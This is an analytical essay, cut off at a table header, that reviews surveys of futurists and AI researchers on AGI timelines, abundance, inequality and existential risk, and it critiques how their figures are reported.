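| Expectation for the next ten years | Late 2023 | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world will be worse off | 60% | 62% | 63% |
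| The world will be better off | 40% | 38% | 37% |
| AI will have a positive effect on global affairs | 51% | 58% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative effect on global affairs | 38% | 29% | 32% |
| Disruption from technology such as AI is the biggest threat to prosperity | – | 6% | 14% |
| AGI will exist | – | – | 58% |
| AI will make lethal battlefield decisions without a human | – | – | 73% |

The last figure comes from Felton's *450 "Experts" Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036*. The Council also asked which area would see the greatest growth in international cooperation, and 20% chose the governance of technology, which is broader than AI.

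Aylward and colleagues stress that expectations of harm from AI are increasing. They rose by three points in the last year but were still six points lower than in 2023, and with samples this size, a three-point change could easily be chance. The increase in worry about jobs is clearer, since it more than doubled. A person who picks AI-driven job losses as the biggest threat to prosperity probably expects AI to be very capable and fears that it will hurt people who live on wages.

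The best evidence in either survey that futurists expect a singularity is that 58% of the Council's respondents thought somebody would achieve AGI by 2036. The Council set a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". But the definition also covers machines that only match people, which would not yet amount to a singularity. The phrase "matches or even surpasses human capabilities" in the Council's summary paraphrases this one question, and the answers don't show how many respondents had surpassing in mind. The published questions on AI don't cover machines that improve themselves, or whether people could still predict or control what followed.

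Respondents also gave no probabilities, so the 58% could include many people who thought AGI only slightly more likely than not.

### AGI in a worse world

The Council asked the same people about AGI and the state of the world, so its results limit how many could have held both of the first two parts of the popular claim. Suppose, generously, that AGI counts as a singularity and a better world counts as a good outcome. If everyone answered both questions, between 0% and 37% expected both AGI and a better world, because only 37% expected a better world. At least 21% must have expected AGI and a worse world, since 58% expected AGI and 63% expected a worse world, and those figures add up to 21 points more than 100%.

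In this panel, 37% expected a better world by 2036, so a majority did not expect both that and AGI by then. Most of those who expected AGI may still have been optimists. If all the optimists expected AGI, they would make up nearly two thirds of the people who did. The Council could settle this by publishing the cross-tabulation, as it has for other pairs of questions.

The pessimism isn't necessarily about AI, either. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% of respondents thought that AI would do more good than harm but that the world would get worse anyway. Answers to other questions suggest why. About 41% of respondents expected another world war within ten years, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, and 44% expected the current decline of democracy to deepen into a "democratic depression". Views on democracy were closely tied to general outlook. Of those who foresaw a democratic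 depression, 83% expected a worse world, while 66% of those who foresaw a democratic renaissance expected a better one.

### Can gloom coexist with abundance?

The 63% is weak evidence that respondents don't expect abundance, because people can expect politics to get worse and goods to get cheaper. Both have happened at once before. Matthew Kroenig, who directs the centre that ran the survey, notes that global democracy has declined in each of the past nineteen years, and his colleagues Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin point out that in 2024 the American economy grew by 2.8% and the Chinese by 5%. A respondent who expected both trends to continue, with AI adding to growth, might expect the world to be richer in 2036 and still say it would be worse off.

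Another finding is harder to reconcile with abundance, as 64% of respondents expected a war in the next ten years fought at least partly over access to fresh water. Water was among the basic needs that Diamandis and Kotler thought technology could meet. A world in which states fight over it hasn't largely ended material want, whatever its total output. At least 22% of respondents must have expected both AGI and a water war, so a fair number foresaw no abundance by 2036 even with machines that equal people at every task.

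The Council asked about the world in 2036, which falls between Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045). Someone who accepted those dates would answer yes to the question about AGI, might well expect turbulence in between, and could tell the Council that the world would be worse off in 2036 and still hope for abundance later. The survey can therefore be evidence against predictions of abundance within ten years, but it has no bearing on predictions of abundance by the middle of the century.

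Emerson Brooking, a specialist at the Atlantic Council, raised the problem of distribution in an interview in the Council's report. He imagined a tool that in ten years helps people with every aspect of daily life, but worried that it would be so expensive to run that only a few people would have access to it.

### Who answered the Council

The respondents came from the Atlantic Council's own network. About half (231 of 447) were American, roughly three quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. Felton calls them a self-selecting group and advises readers to treat the results with considerable caution. The Council describes them as "geostrategists and foresight practitioners" but doesn't separate the two groups' results, so it is unknown how many would call themselves futurists. People who study war and diplomacy may also be more alert to wars than to falling prices.

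The panel's age probably affected the results on AI. In the 2023 survey, 56% of respondents over fifty expected AI to have good effects and 33% expected bad ones, while among those under fifty, 39% expected good effects and 52% bad ones. If the two age groups had been the same size that year, the overall result would have been about 48% positive and 43% negative, without the positive majority. Respondents in the private sector were also much more positive than the rest. The Council found that pessimism about the world as a whole was about as common among young and old, men and women, and Americans and others.

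Some of the panel's forecasts are unstable. The share expecting somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years rose from 37% in 2023 to 48% in 2024, then fell to 22% in 2025. The share expecting a Chinese attack on Taiwan fell from 70% to 50% and returned to 70% over four surveys. The ten-year outlook can hardly have changed that much in a year, so the swings probably reflect reactions to the news or a change in who answered. The 58% for AGI may be just as unstable, but the articles on the earlier surveys contain no comparable figure.

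The panel's members also often forecast outside their own fields. When 58% of them said China would be the top economic power by 2036, Lipsky and Yin, who work on economics at the Council, replied that they were "very likely wrong". The Council's technology staff were also cautious about AGI. Tess deBlanc-Knowles said it was not certain that current methods would lead to it, and Brooking expected progress to hit something like a ceiling soon. But their colleague Graham Brookie thought AGI highly likely.

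### How far the professionals agree

Professional futurists agree most about the environment. In the Ipsos survey, 96% feared environmental disaster unless habits change quickly, and more than 80% of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected at least one year in the coming decade to be 2°C or more warmer than preindustrial times. They are much more divided on AI: 49% expected it to create more jobs than it destroys, 56% expected it to be good for the world, and 58% expected AGI. Nearly three quarters of the Council's respondents expected machines that kill without human approval, the only AI forecast with that much agreement.

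The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, got a similar result when it surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that the experts "disagreed on almost everything" but agreed that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that could be coming.

Futurists also disagree about subjects other than AI. In *Facing the Global Megacrisis*, Halal and Marien (2011) asked experts and others to judge four scenarios for the world, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic. The two authors could not agree on a conclusion, so the paper ends with two separate analyses, one guardedly optimistic and the other decidedly pessimistic.

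## The Pew and Elon University canvassings of technology experts

Ipsos and the Atlantic Council counted how many futurists held a view but collected little about why they held it. In 2004, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina began asking technology experts for their reasons. They worked together until 2023, and Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center has continued alone since. Each round is a canvassing, which collects answers from invited experts and is not meant to represent any population. Some experts predict abundance outright in their written answers, so quotations supporting the popular claim are easy to find.

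### How a canvassing works

The researchers, Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie, invite people from a list that began with a 2003 study of people who had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. They keep adding engineers, executives, scholars, officials, campaigners and futurists. They send everyone on the list a link to an online questionnaire and encourage them to forward it to others who might be interested. Respondents answer a few multiple-choice questions and then an open question at whatever length they like, though in the 2025 round the researchers suggested 500 to 1,000 words in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. The researchers then sort the written answers by theme and publish them, lightly edited, with or without the writer's name.

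Most people invited to these canvassings don't reply. According to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018), more than 10,000 people were invited in the summer of 2018, and 985 answered at least one question. A similar number of invitations in the winter of 2022–23 produced only 305 respondents. An exact response rate can't be calculated because some respondents weren't on the invitation list and were forwarded the invitation by others.

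Pew and Elon call the canvassings "nonscientific", and Pew warns that the results describe only the people who took part. Selection bias is therefore a risk here too.

It is also unclear how many respondents are futurists. In 2018, 13% of the 519 people who described their main interest, or about 67 people, chose "futurists or consultants". The share was 18% in the next canvassing discussed here and 14% in the one after. The published results don't separate futurists from consultants, or this group's answers from everyone else's. The rounds also share some participants, including the futurists Jamais Cascio and Barry Chudakov, who are named as participants in all five canvassings below.

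### The closed questions from 2018 to 2026

Each round had a question that seems to measure optimism, but the researchers asked about something different each time.

| Fieldwork | Invited | Responded | Subject of the question | Favourable | Mixed | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | over 10,000 | 979 | Whether AI will leave most people better off in 2030 | 63% | not offered | 37% |
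| Winter 2022–23 | over 10,000 | 305 | Own feelings about digital change by 2035 | 18% | 42% | 37% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,000 | 328 | Own feelings about advances toward AGI by 2040 | 16% | 39% | 37% |
| Winter 2024–25 | over 2,000 | 301 | How AI will change the essence of being human in ten years | 16% | 50% | 23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | over 4,000 | 386 | How satisfied most people will be with AI's influence over their lives | 31% | 33% | 32% |

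In 2018, Pew and Elon asked experts whether, by 2030, advancing AI would most likely "enhance human capacities and empower them", so that most people would be "better off than they are today", or "lessen human autonomy and agency to such an extent" that most people would not be. The first answer, which 63% chose, is a weaker claim than abundance. Twelve years of ordinary economic growth could leave most people better off while scarcity remained about as common as before.

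The 37% is just as easy to misread, because "not better off" includes people whose lives stay the same. Answering anonymously in Elon University's *Survey X* (2018), a professor of information science wrote that for most people "there will be minimal impact, hence my answer", and a telecommunications consultant thought AI might well bring general benefits, but probably not by 2030. Neither predicted harm. Kelleher (2018) nevertheless reported the figure under the headline *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*.

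For the second canvassing, *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes*, Anderson and Rainie (2023) asked experts to describe the most beneficial and most harmful changes they thought likely by 2035. They then asked whether, "on balance", these changes made the experts more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, equally excited and concerned, or neither, or whether the experts expected little real change.

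The favourable shares of 63% in 2018 and 18% in this round are not directly comparable, because the 2018 question had no middle option and 42% chose one in this round. If those people had been forced to take a side, the favourable share could have been anywhere from 18% to 60%. The same calculation for the winter of 2024–25 gives a range of 16% to 66%. The figures are therefore compatible with either a steep fall in optimism or almost no change.

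The shift from asking for forecasts to asking about feelings also matters, because someone who expects AI to make most people richer might still feel more concerned than excited if she sees a small chance of catastrophe. The two 2023 rounds are the easiest to compare, since both asked about excitement and concern, and they produced nearly the same answers. But the first question covered digital technology in general, while the second covered only AGI.

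The fourth canvassing, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035*, asked how interactions with AI would change "the essence of being human", including what people value and how they see themselves. Half of the respondents expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure. On individual agency, the ability to act independently, 44% expected mostly negative change and 29% mostly positive. In answer to another question, 23% predicted "fundamental, revolutionary change" in people's capacities and behaviour within ten years. That question is perhaps the closest these canvassings come to asking about a singularity, a word that appears in none of the closed questions described here, but a person could predict such change without expecting machines to surpass humans.

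In the most recent round, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. The researchers changed the question from earlier rounds, asking how satisfied most people would be with AI's influence once its role had grown that much. Because the main theme was resilience, they invited specialists in the subject, and about half of the more than 4,000 invitations went to people new to the database.

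### Growth and inequality by 2040

The autumn 2023 canvassing has the most useful figures on abundance because the researchers asked about several parts of it separately. Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, asked whether AI's impact by 2040 would be more positive or more negative in each of about two dozen areas, and roughly 250 people answered each question. The table below combines the "far more" and "somewhat more" answers and leaves out those who expected little or no impact.

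| AI's impact by 2040 on | More positive | Equal | More negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare systems and medical treatment | 78% | 13% | 16% |
| Overall economic performance | 61% | 25% | 12% |
| People's physical and mental health | 30% | 35% | 32% |
| People's opportunities for employment | 27% | 29% | 43% |
| Reducing wealth inequalities | 12% | 14% | 70% |

Most respondents expected AI to help the economy, and an even larger majority expected it to make inequality worse, or at least harder to reduce. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% expected both effects. No more than 12% could have expected AI to help the economy and reduce inequality.

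This doesn't quite rule out that most respondents expected abundance, since in a rich enough world even the poorest could have plenty while a few people owned nearly everything. But the 61% doesn't show that most did, because it includes anyone who expected even a small boost to growth. Respondents were also very hopeful about medicine, yet they split almost evenly over whether AI would be good for people's health.

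These respondents were also divided about AGI. Forty-five percent thought it very or somewhat likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that somebody had achieved it, and 49% thought this very or somewhat unlikely. The published question doesn't define AGI, and scientific consensus is a stricter test than AGI existing. Forty-eight percent thought it likely that AGI could threaten humanity's existence at some point, and 46% thought it unlikely.

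The published tables contain at least one mistake, because the percentages for the criminal justice system add up to 128%. The two main negative figures match those in the row above, on politics and elections, so somebody probably copied them by accident. The rows on the economy and inequality add up to about 100%.

### Abundance in the written answers

One essay that the Imagining the Digital Future Center published from the 2040 canvassing makes the popular claim almost in full. Its writer expected intelligence from AI, matter from asteroid mining and energy from clean sources, and thought that together they could provide "effectively unlimited material abundance". Robots would do the work that people don't want to do. Virtual reality would give people many of the experiences for which they now need possessions, reducing demand for materials and energy. The writer dismissed fears of an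 AI apocalypse and argued that a self-aware AGI would be more likely to protect people from mistakes such as nuclear war.

The argument depends on its opening condition, "Assuming AGI is achieved soon", but only 45% of respondents to that canvassing thought a scientific consensus on AGI likely by 2040. The writer's timetable is also slower than the language suggests, because by 2040 people would only have "begun to establish" a model society of sustainable abundance.

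The Imagining the Digital Future Center published a second essay from the same canvassing that also discusses an "age of abundance" but doesn't predict one. It describes positive, negative and middling futures, and in all three people become better at producing what they need to survive. But it warns that people may be able to produce plenty and still not do so. In the positive future, a universal basic income frees people to care for others, make art or study. In the negative one, powerful people take the gains from AI, nobody redistributes them, and extreme poverty grows alongside stockpiles of consumer goods.

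This writer called the negative future "frighteningly likely", arguing that people have learned to compete for scarce goods, that their economic theory assumes scarcity, and that they may therefore refuse abundance even when they can produce it. The two writers also disagreed about the technology, since the second thought AGI was "still way beyond the 2040 horizon".

Respondents in the other rounds disagreed in similar ways. In 2018 an anonymous software architect described AI as "a prerequisite to achieving a post-scarcity world", and added that everyone would be better off if society could adjust to a shrinking demand for labour. A strategy consultant in the same collection expected the wealthy to use AI to consolidate their power and rob the other 99%. An Internet Hall of Fame member thought most people would be no better off because they would "not be able to control their lives". In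 a signed answer published by Elon University, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought it more likely than not that people would use AI to make the world better, and said they could "virtually eliminate global poverty". He added that they could also use it to concentrate wealth and power, and that neither outcome was inevitable.

The 2026 answers are just as mixed. Jonathan Kolber, who wrote *A Celebration Society*, looked forward to machines freeing people from "drudgery and survival issues", with a basic income for the unemployed. The policy analyst Adam Thierer expected AI to bring profound benefits and thought people would rise to the challenge. The political scientist Dave Karpf wrote that "the profits will be privatized and the misery will be socialized". Mikhail Samin, who co-founded an AI safety institute, expected people to "stop existing". The title of another essay, in the Imagining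 the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, presents AI as a tool that can generate abundance only if people design the right systems around it.

### Why a quotation is not a count

None of these quotations shows how many respondents agreed with it. Suppose 166 people write answers, as they did for the 2040 canvassing, and 5 predict abundance while 50 expect wealth to become more concentrated. An editor showing the range of opinion might print one answer of each kind. The two views would then look equally common to readers, although ten times as many respondents held the second. A journalist looking for a striking line would probably choose "effectively unlimited material abundance" over the information scientist's "minimal impact", whichever was more typical.

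Even a full count of the essays would be hard to interpret. The open question in the 2040 canvassing was how life would change and what people would gain or lose. A respondent who expected abundance might have written about schools or privacy instead, so the number who mentioned abundance would be only the minimum number who expected it. Respondents also saw the multiple-choice questions on wealth inequality and existential risk before they wrote anything, which could have prompted some to discuss those subjects.

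Anderson and Rainie describe the themes of the essays with words such as "many" and "some" and give no counts. For example, they say that respondents in 2026 were most worried about the loss of human agency, and that "some" foresaw techno-feudalism, in which the owners of capital and data centres take all the gains in productivity. A percentage printed near a list of themes can mislead. In the 2023 report, they introduce the harms by saying that 79% of respondents were at least as concerned as excited, and then list fears that include rising poverty and inequality, but the 79% is not the share who feared those things. It includes the 42% who were equally excited and concerned, whom they count again when they introduce the benefits.

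The 2026 summary claims more than its evidence supports. It states that the "vast majority" of respondents wanted society to build a coordinated "resilience infrastructure". None of the published multiple-choice questions covers this, so the claim must come from the written answers, which only 251 of the 386 respondents gave. Even if all 251 had called for such an infrastructure, they would have made up 65% of respondents. The center's list of its reports says only "the majority". The summary also reports that 33% of respondents expected people to be satisfied with AI's influence and 31% expected them to be dissatisfied, but the results tables show 31% for satisfied and 32% for dissatisfied.

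### The case for collecting reasons

In their defence, the canvassings were meant mainly to collect ideas and reasoning rather than to measure opinion. The center describes its mission as discovering and sharing "a diverse range of opinions and ideas", and in 2025 it asked essayists for "the reasoning behind your expectations". A varied group of thoughtful people may serve that purpose better than a random sample. An argument that only one respondent makes can still be right, and readers can judge it without knowing how many others agree.

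Written answers also show how people understood a closed question. Only the anonymous comments from 2018 show that some of the 37% expected AI to do little by 2030 and were not afraid of it. In the two essays from November 2023, both writers expected people to become able to produce far more, but they disagreed about when AGI would come and whether people would share what it helped to produce. A question about optimism would have missed that disagreement, but a pollster could ask about each point separately.

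A study can also count opinions and collect reasons in separate stages. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts based in the United States and then interviewed 30 of the participants in depth.

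## Polls at conferences on advanced AI

Organisers of conferences on human-level and superhuman AI have often polled their attendees. Most attendees take the prospect of such AI seriously, so their answers are no guide to what futurists in general expect. But the polls can be used to test whether people who expect machines to overtake humans also expect the result to be good.

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked, among other things, about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, about half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

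### The AGI-09 survey

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who want to build AGI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that six were PhD students and all but four were actively doing AI research. The survey measured progress towards AGI by four milestones: passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, passing a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and going beyond human level.

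Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, list the median years by which these experts saw a 50% chance of success: 2030 for the exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. But Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, report that the experts "strongly disagree" about when the milestones would come and in what order, though they agreed that the superhuman milestone would come last or at the same time as another. An expert who put superhuman AI in the same year as Nobel-quality science was in effect predicting a very fast take-off.

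The survey's question about outcomes asked only how likely a negative one would be for humanity if the first machine to pass a Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 experts put the chance above 60% in all three cases, and Goertzel and colleagues write that opinions "diverged wildly". An expert who answered 20% might have expected abundance otherwise, or little change.

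Abundance did come up in the comments. One expert thought societies could come to see AGI as an invention that provided "great wealth, great health" and an early, pleasant retirement for everyone. Another expected computers to do the work of doctors, lawyers and scientists "for pennies an hour" within thirty years, but added that this would probably eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs. Goertzel and colleagues thought the comments showed that hope for an outcome that benefits everyone motivates much AGI research. That seems plausible, but researchers can hope for such an outcome without thinking it likely.

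People who write about these polls often use "optimistic" to mean that somebody expects AI soon. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, for example, describes the participants as probably "highly selected for being optimistic about the timing of human-level AI". An expert who expected AI to pass a Turing test early could also have been one of the four who thought disaster likely, so the word could mislead readers into thinking that the participants expected AI to turn out well.

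### The 2011 Winter Intelligence poll

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran a poll in January 2011 at a conference organised by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where both worked. They collected 35 paper forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median year given for a 50% chance of reaching this level was 2050, but individual answers ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people implied that it would never happen.

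This time the form also covered good outcomes. Respondents divided their probability among five options, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe", and put most of it at the two ends. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, so the pattern did not come only from a split between optimists and pessimists.

Sandberg and Bostrom also checked whether people's dates were related to their views on outcomes. People who put the 10% date later were more likely to expect neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8, so those who thought human-level machines might come soon tended to expect large consequences. They found no significant link between early dates and either good or bad outcomes. With 35 forms and about 120 pairs of variables to compare, only a strong link could have passed their test, so a weak one may exist. They called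 the poll an informal survey of "an already self-selected group" and advised taking it with a large grain of salt.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2012 and 2013, inviting 549 people from four groups. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI group had attended two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and one on its impacts and risks. The EETN group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The TOP100 group was the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

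Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then asked how likely it was that, if HLMI existed, there would be machine intelligence within 2 years and within 30 years that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Müller and Bostrom call this superintelligence. The table gives the medians.

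| Group | Invited | Replied | 50% chance of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

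The abstract summarises these dates as a 50% chance of HLMI "around 2040-2050", rising to 90% by 2075. The medians exclude respondents who answered "never". This hardly affects the 50% date, because only 7 respondents said the chance would never reach 50%, but 28 said it would never reach 90%. Counting those 28 as the latest answers would move the 90% median to roughly the 60th percentile of the people who gave a year, which must be 2075 or later.

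The overall figures also depend heavily on the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Its members were the most likely to reply and expected HLMI earliest. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once for each group, so there were probably fewer than 170 respondents. Some may also have answered the earlier conference polls. Müller and Bostrom mention a "significant overlap" between the AGI-09 participants and those polled in 2011, so similar results at these conferences do not independently confirm each other.

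The groups also differed in how much they knew about who was running the poll. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the PT-AI and AGI groups attended. They kept the words "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of the questions so that nobody would associate the poll with a particular camp. But they told the most cited authors in their letter that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. A sceptic who read that title could guess what the poll was for and might well have ignored it.

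At least one sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, refused to take part. Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, replied that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and urged them by personal email to respond. Of the three who did, two expected HLMI earlier than both their group's average and its median, and the third gave a date between the two figures. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that the sample is too small for a confident judgment. The check also compared only dates, so it does not show whether hopeful people were more likely to reply than worried ones.

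### How fast a take-off

These experts mostly did not expect a fast take-off. The median chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 10%, and even in the AGI group it was only 15%. The 75% chance within 30 years is compatible with a slow take-off, in which people have decades to adjust as machines improve. A change that slow would not be the intelligence explosion Good described. The question also covered only timing, so a respondent could have answered 90% because she expected human engineers to keep making steady progress.

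The groups differed most over how likely superintelligence was to follow HLMI within 30 years. The AGI group thought it almost certain, whereas the most cited authors thought it as likely as not. The groups also disagreed about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer, was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors.

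### How good a result

Müller and Bostrom asked about outcomes using nearly the same five options as the 2011 poll. Respondents again assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among the options for its overall long-run impact on humanity. The table shows the average probability each group gave each option.

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
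|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The good options received 52% in total and the bad ones 31%. The first figure could be quoted to call these experts optimists, and the second to call them alarmed. Müller and Bostrom quote the second in their closing section. Their paper discusses the question under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but respondents were judging the impact of HLMI. This distinction matters most for the cited authors, who saw only an even chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within 30 years.

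Respondents gave an "extremely good" outcome an average probability of 24%, so most of them must have thought it less likely than not. If more than half had given it at least 50%, the average would have been above 25%, even if everyone else had put zero. By the same reasoning, most respondents in the PT-AI group and in the TOP100 group must also have thought it less likely than not. The averages in the AGI and EETN groups were high enough that a majority could have given it at least 50%.

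An "extremely good" outcome need not involve abundance. On the questionnaire, "extremely bad" was followed by "existential catastrophe" in brackets, but "extremely good" had no such explanation. Different respondents might have had in mind an end to poverty, an end to disease, or people living peacefully alongside wiser machines. Abundance could also fall under "on balance good" or even "on balance bad" if people in a rich world had lost control of their own affairs. If abundance always counts as extremely good, these experts gave it at most a 24% chance on average, even assuming that HLMI would exist.

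### Conference-goers and the most cited authors

Comparing the AGI group with the most cited authors is the best test of whether belief in a take-off goes with optimism. The AGI group was much more confident of superintelligence, giving it a median probability of 90% within 30 years, against 50% for the cited authors. But it was slightly less confident of a good outcome (53% against 60%) and gave existential catastrophe a higher probability (24% against 8%). It also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome. The AGI group put 52% on the two extreme options combined and the cited authors put 28%, which fits the 2011 finding that people who expected machines soon expected large consequences, whether good or bad.

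Of the four groups, the two most confident of superintelligence (AGI and PT-AI) gave good outcomes the least probability. Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, and the difference could have other explanations. The AGI group was polled only about ten days after its conferences, one of which was on the risks of AGI. Its members may have been unusually worried because they had just heard several talks about catastrophe, or they may have attended because they were already worried.

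Müller and Bostrom attribute the difference to a divide between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). But they say that the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work, so "theoretical" does not fit that group well. A better test would be whether the individuals who expected a rapid take-off also expected a good outcome. Other researchers could check this with the anonymised raw data that Müller and Bostrom put on a website.

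Two AI companies, GoodAI and SingularityNET, ran a later poll at a conference on human-level AI in Prague in August 2018. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that 37% of respondents thought people would create human-level AI within 10 years, and another 28% thought it would take 20. The published results did not include the outcome question. Both the companies and the attendees had a professional interest in the subject.

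### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security conducted the most recent poll of this kind in February 2026, surveying the people due to attend. The summit is a small meeting for leaders in the effort to prevent existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them, and described these people as "leaders and key thinkers in the x-risk and AI safety communities".

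The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. It asked when such a system would be feasible, even if nobody had yet adopted it. The median year for a 50% chance was 2033, and half of the respondents gave a year from 2031 to 2036. By 2030, 22% saw at least a 50% chance, rising to 73% by 2035. Several said they gave later years because of robotics and would have given earlier ones for office work alone.

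Respondents agreed much less about danger. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see slightly more risk. The correlation was −0.25, which could be due to chance in a group of 59, but it does not support the idea that people who expect AGI soon expect it to go well.

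Unfortunately, the survey had no questions about benefits, although machines that met its definition of AGI would supply much of what abundance requires. The 75% of probability outside the 25% estimate covers every future in which people survive and keep some control, rich or poor, so it is not the probability of a good future. Some of the futures within the 25% might be good. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought this "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". A world that machines ran on people's behalf could count as disempowerment in this survey and still meet everyone's material needs.

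The remaining questions were about where people working on existential risk should direct more effort. The most popular answer, chosen by 43 of the 59 respondents, was AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, for example through a permanent authoritarian state. This worry resembles the doubts about distribution that many of the futurists raised in earlier surveys.

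Commenters on the published results disputed how much the apparent agreement meant. One said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read memos by central figures who held those ideas, then polled them and presented the result as agreement among leaders. He guessed the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent, that many people had probably answered before reading them, and that the results showed a wide range of views. Another commenter listed several schools of thought outside the main circle, and an attendee estimated that about half of them were decently represented.

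The criticism is strongest for the 43 who wanted more work on human takeover, because widely read memos had argued for that. It is weaker for the risk estimates, which ranged from 5% to 95% and so show little consensus. The close agreement on dates could easily reflect who was invited. A third commenter noted that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and surveys of published AI researchers have found a much wider spread of dates.

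### How fast digital minds might multiply

The summit survey also had no question about how quickly things would change after AGI. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked a related question about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Their 67 respondents included AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Of the respondents, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds could collectively have as much capacity for well-being or suffering as a billion people.

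That would be extraordinarily fast, but it is not a forecast of an intelligence explosion, because a company could create a billion such minds by running copies of one program, without any copy becoming more intelligent. For this forecast, Caviola and Saad also told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, though the median respondent gave digital minds only a 40% chance of existing by then. They warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds especially important. Even so, the respondents reached no consensus on whether the lives of these minds would be good or bad overall, although they leaned slightly towards good.

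## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever their views on superhuman machines. The conference polls, by contrast, surveyed people who had come to discuss advanced AI. AI Impacts has run its survey four times with nearly the same questions. In one question, respondents read the argument for an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely it is to be right.

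Few of these researchers study the future for a living, so they are futurists only in a loose sense. But writers who want an expert estimate of when human-level AI will arrive often quote them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the report on the first wave was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

### Whom AI Impacts asks

| Fieldwork | Researchers invited | Responses analysed | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
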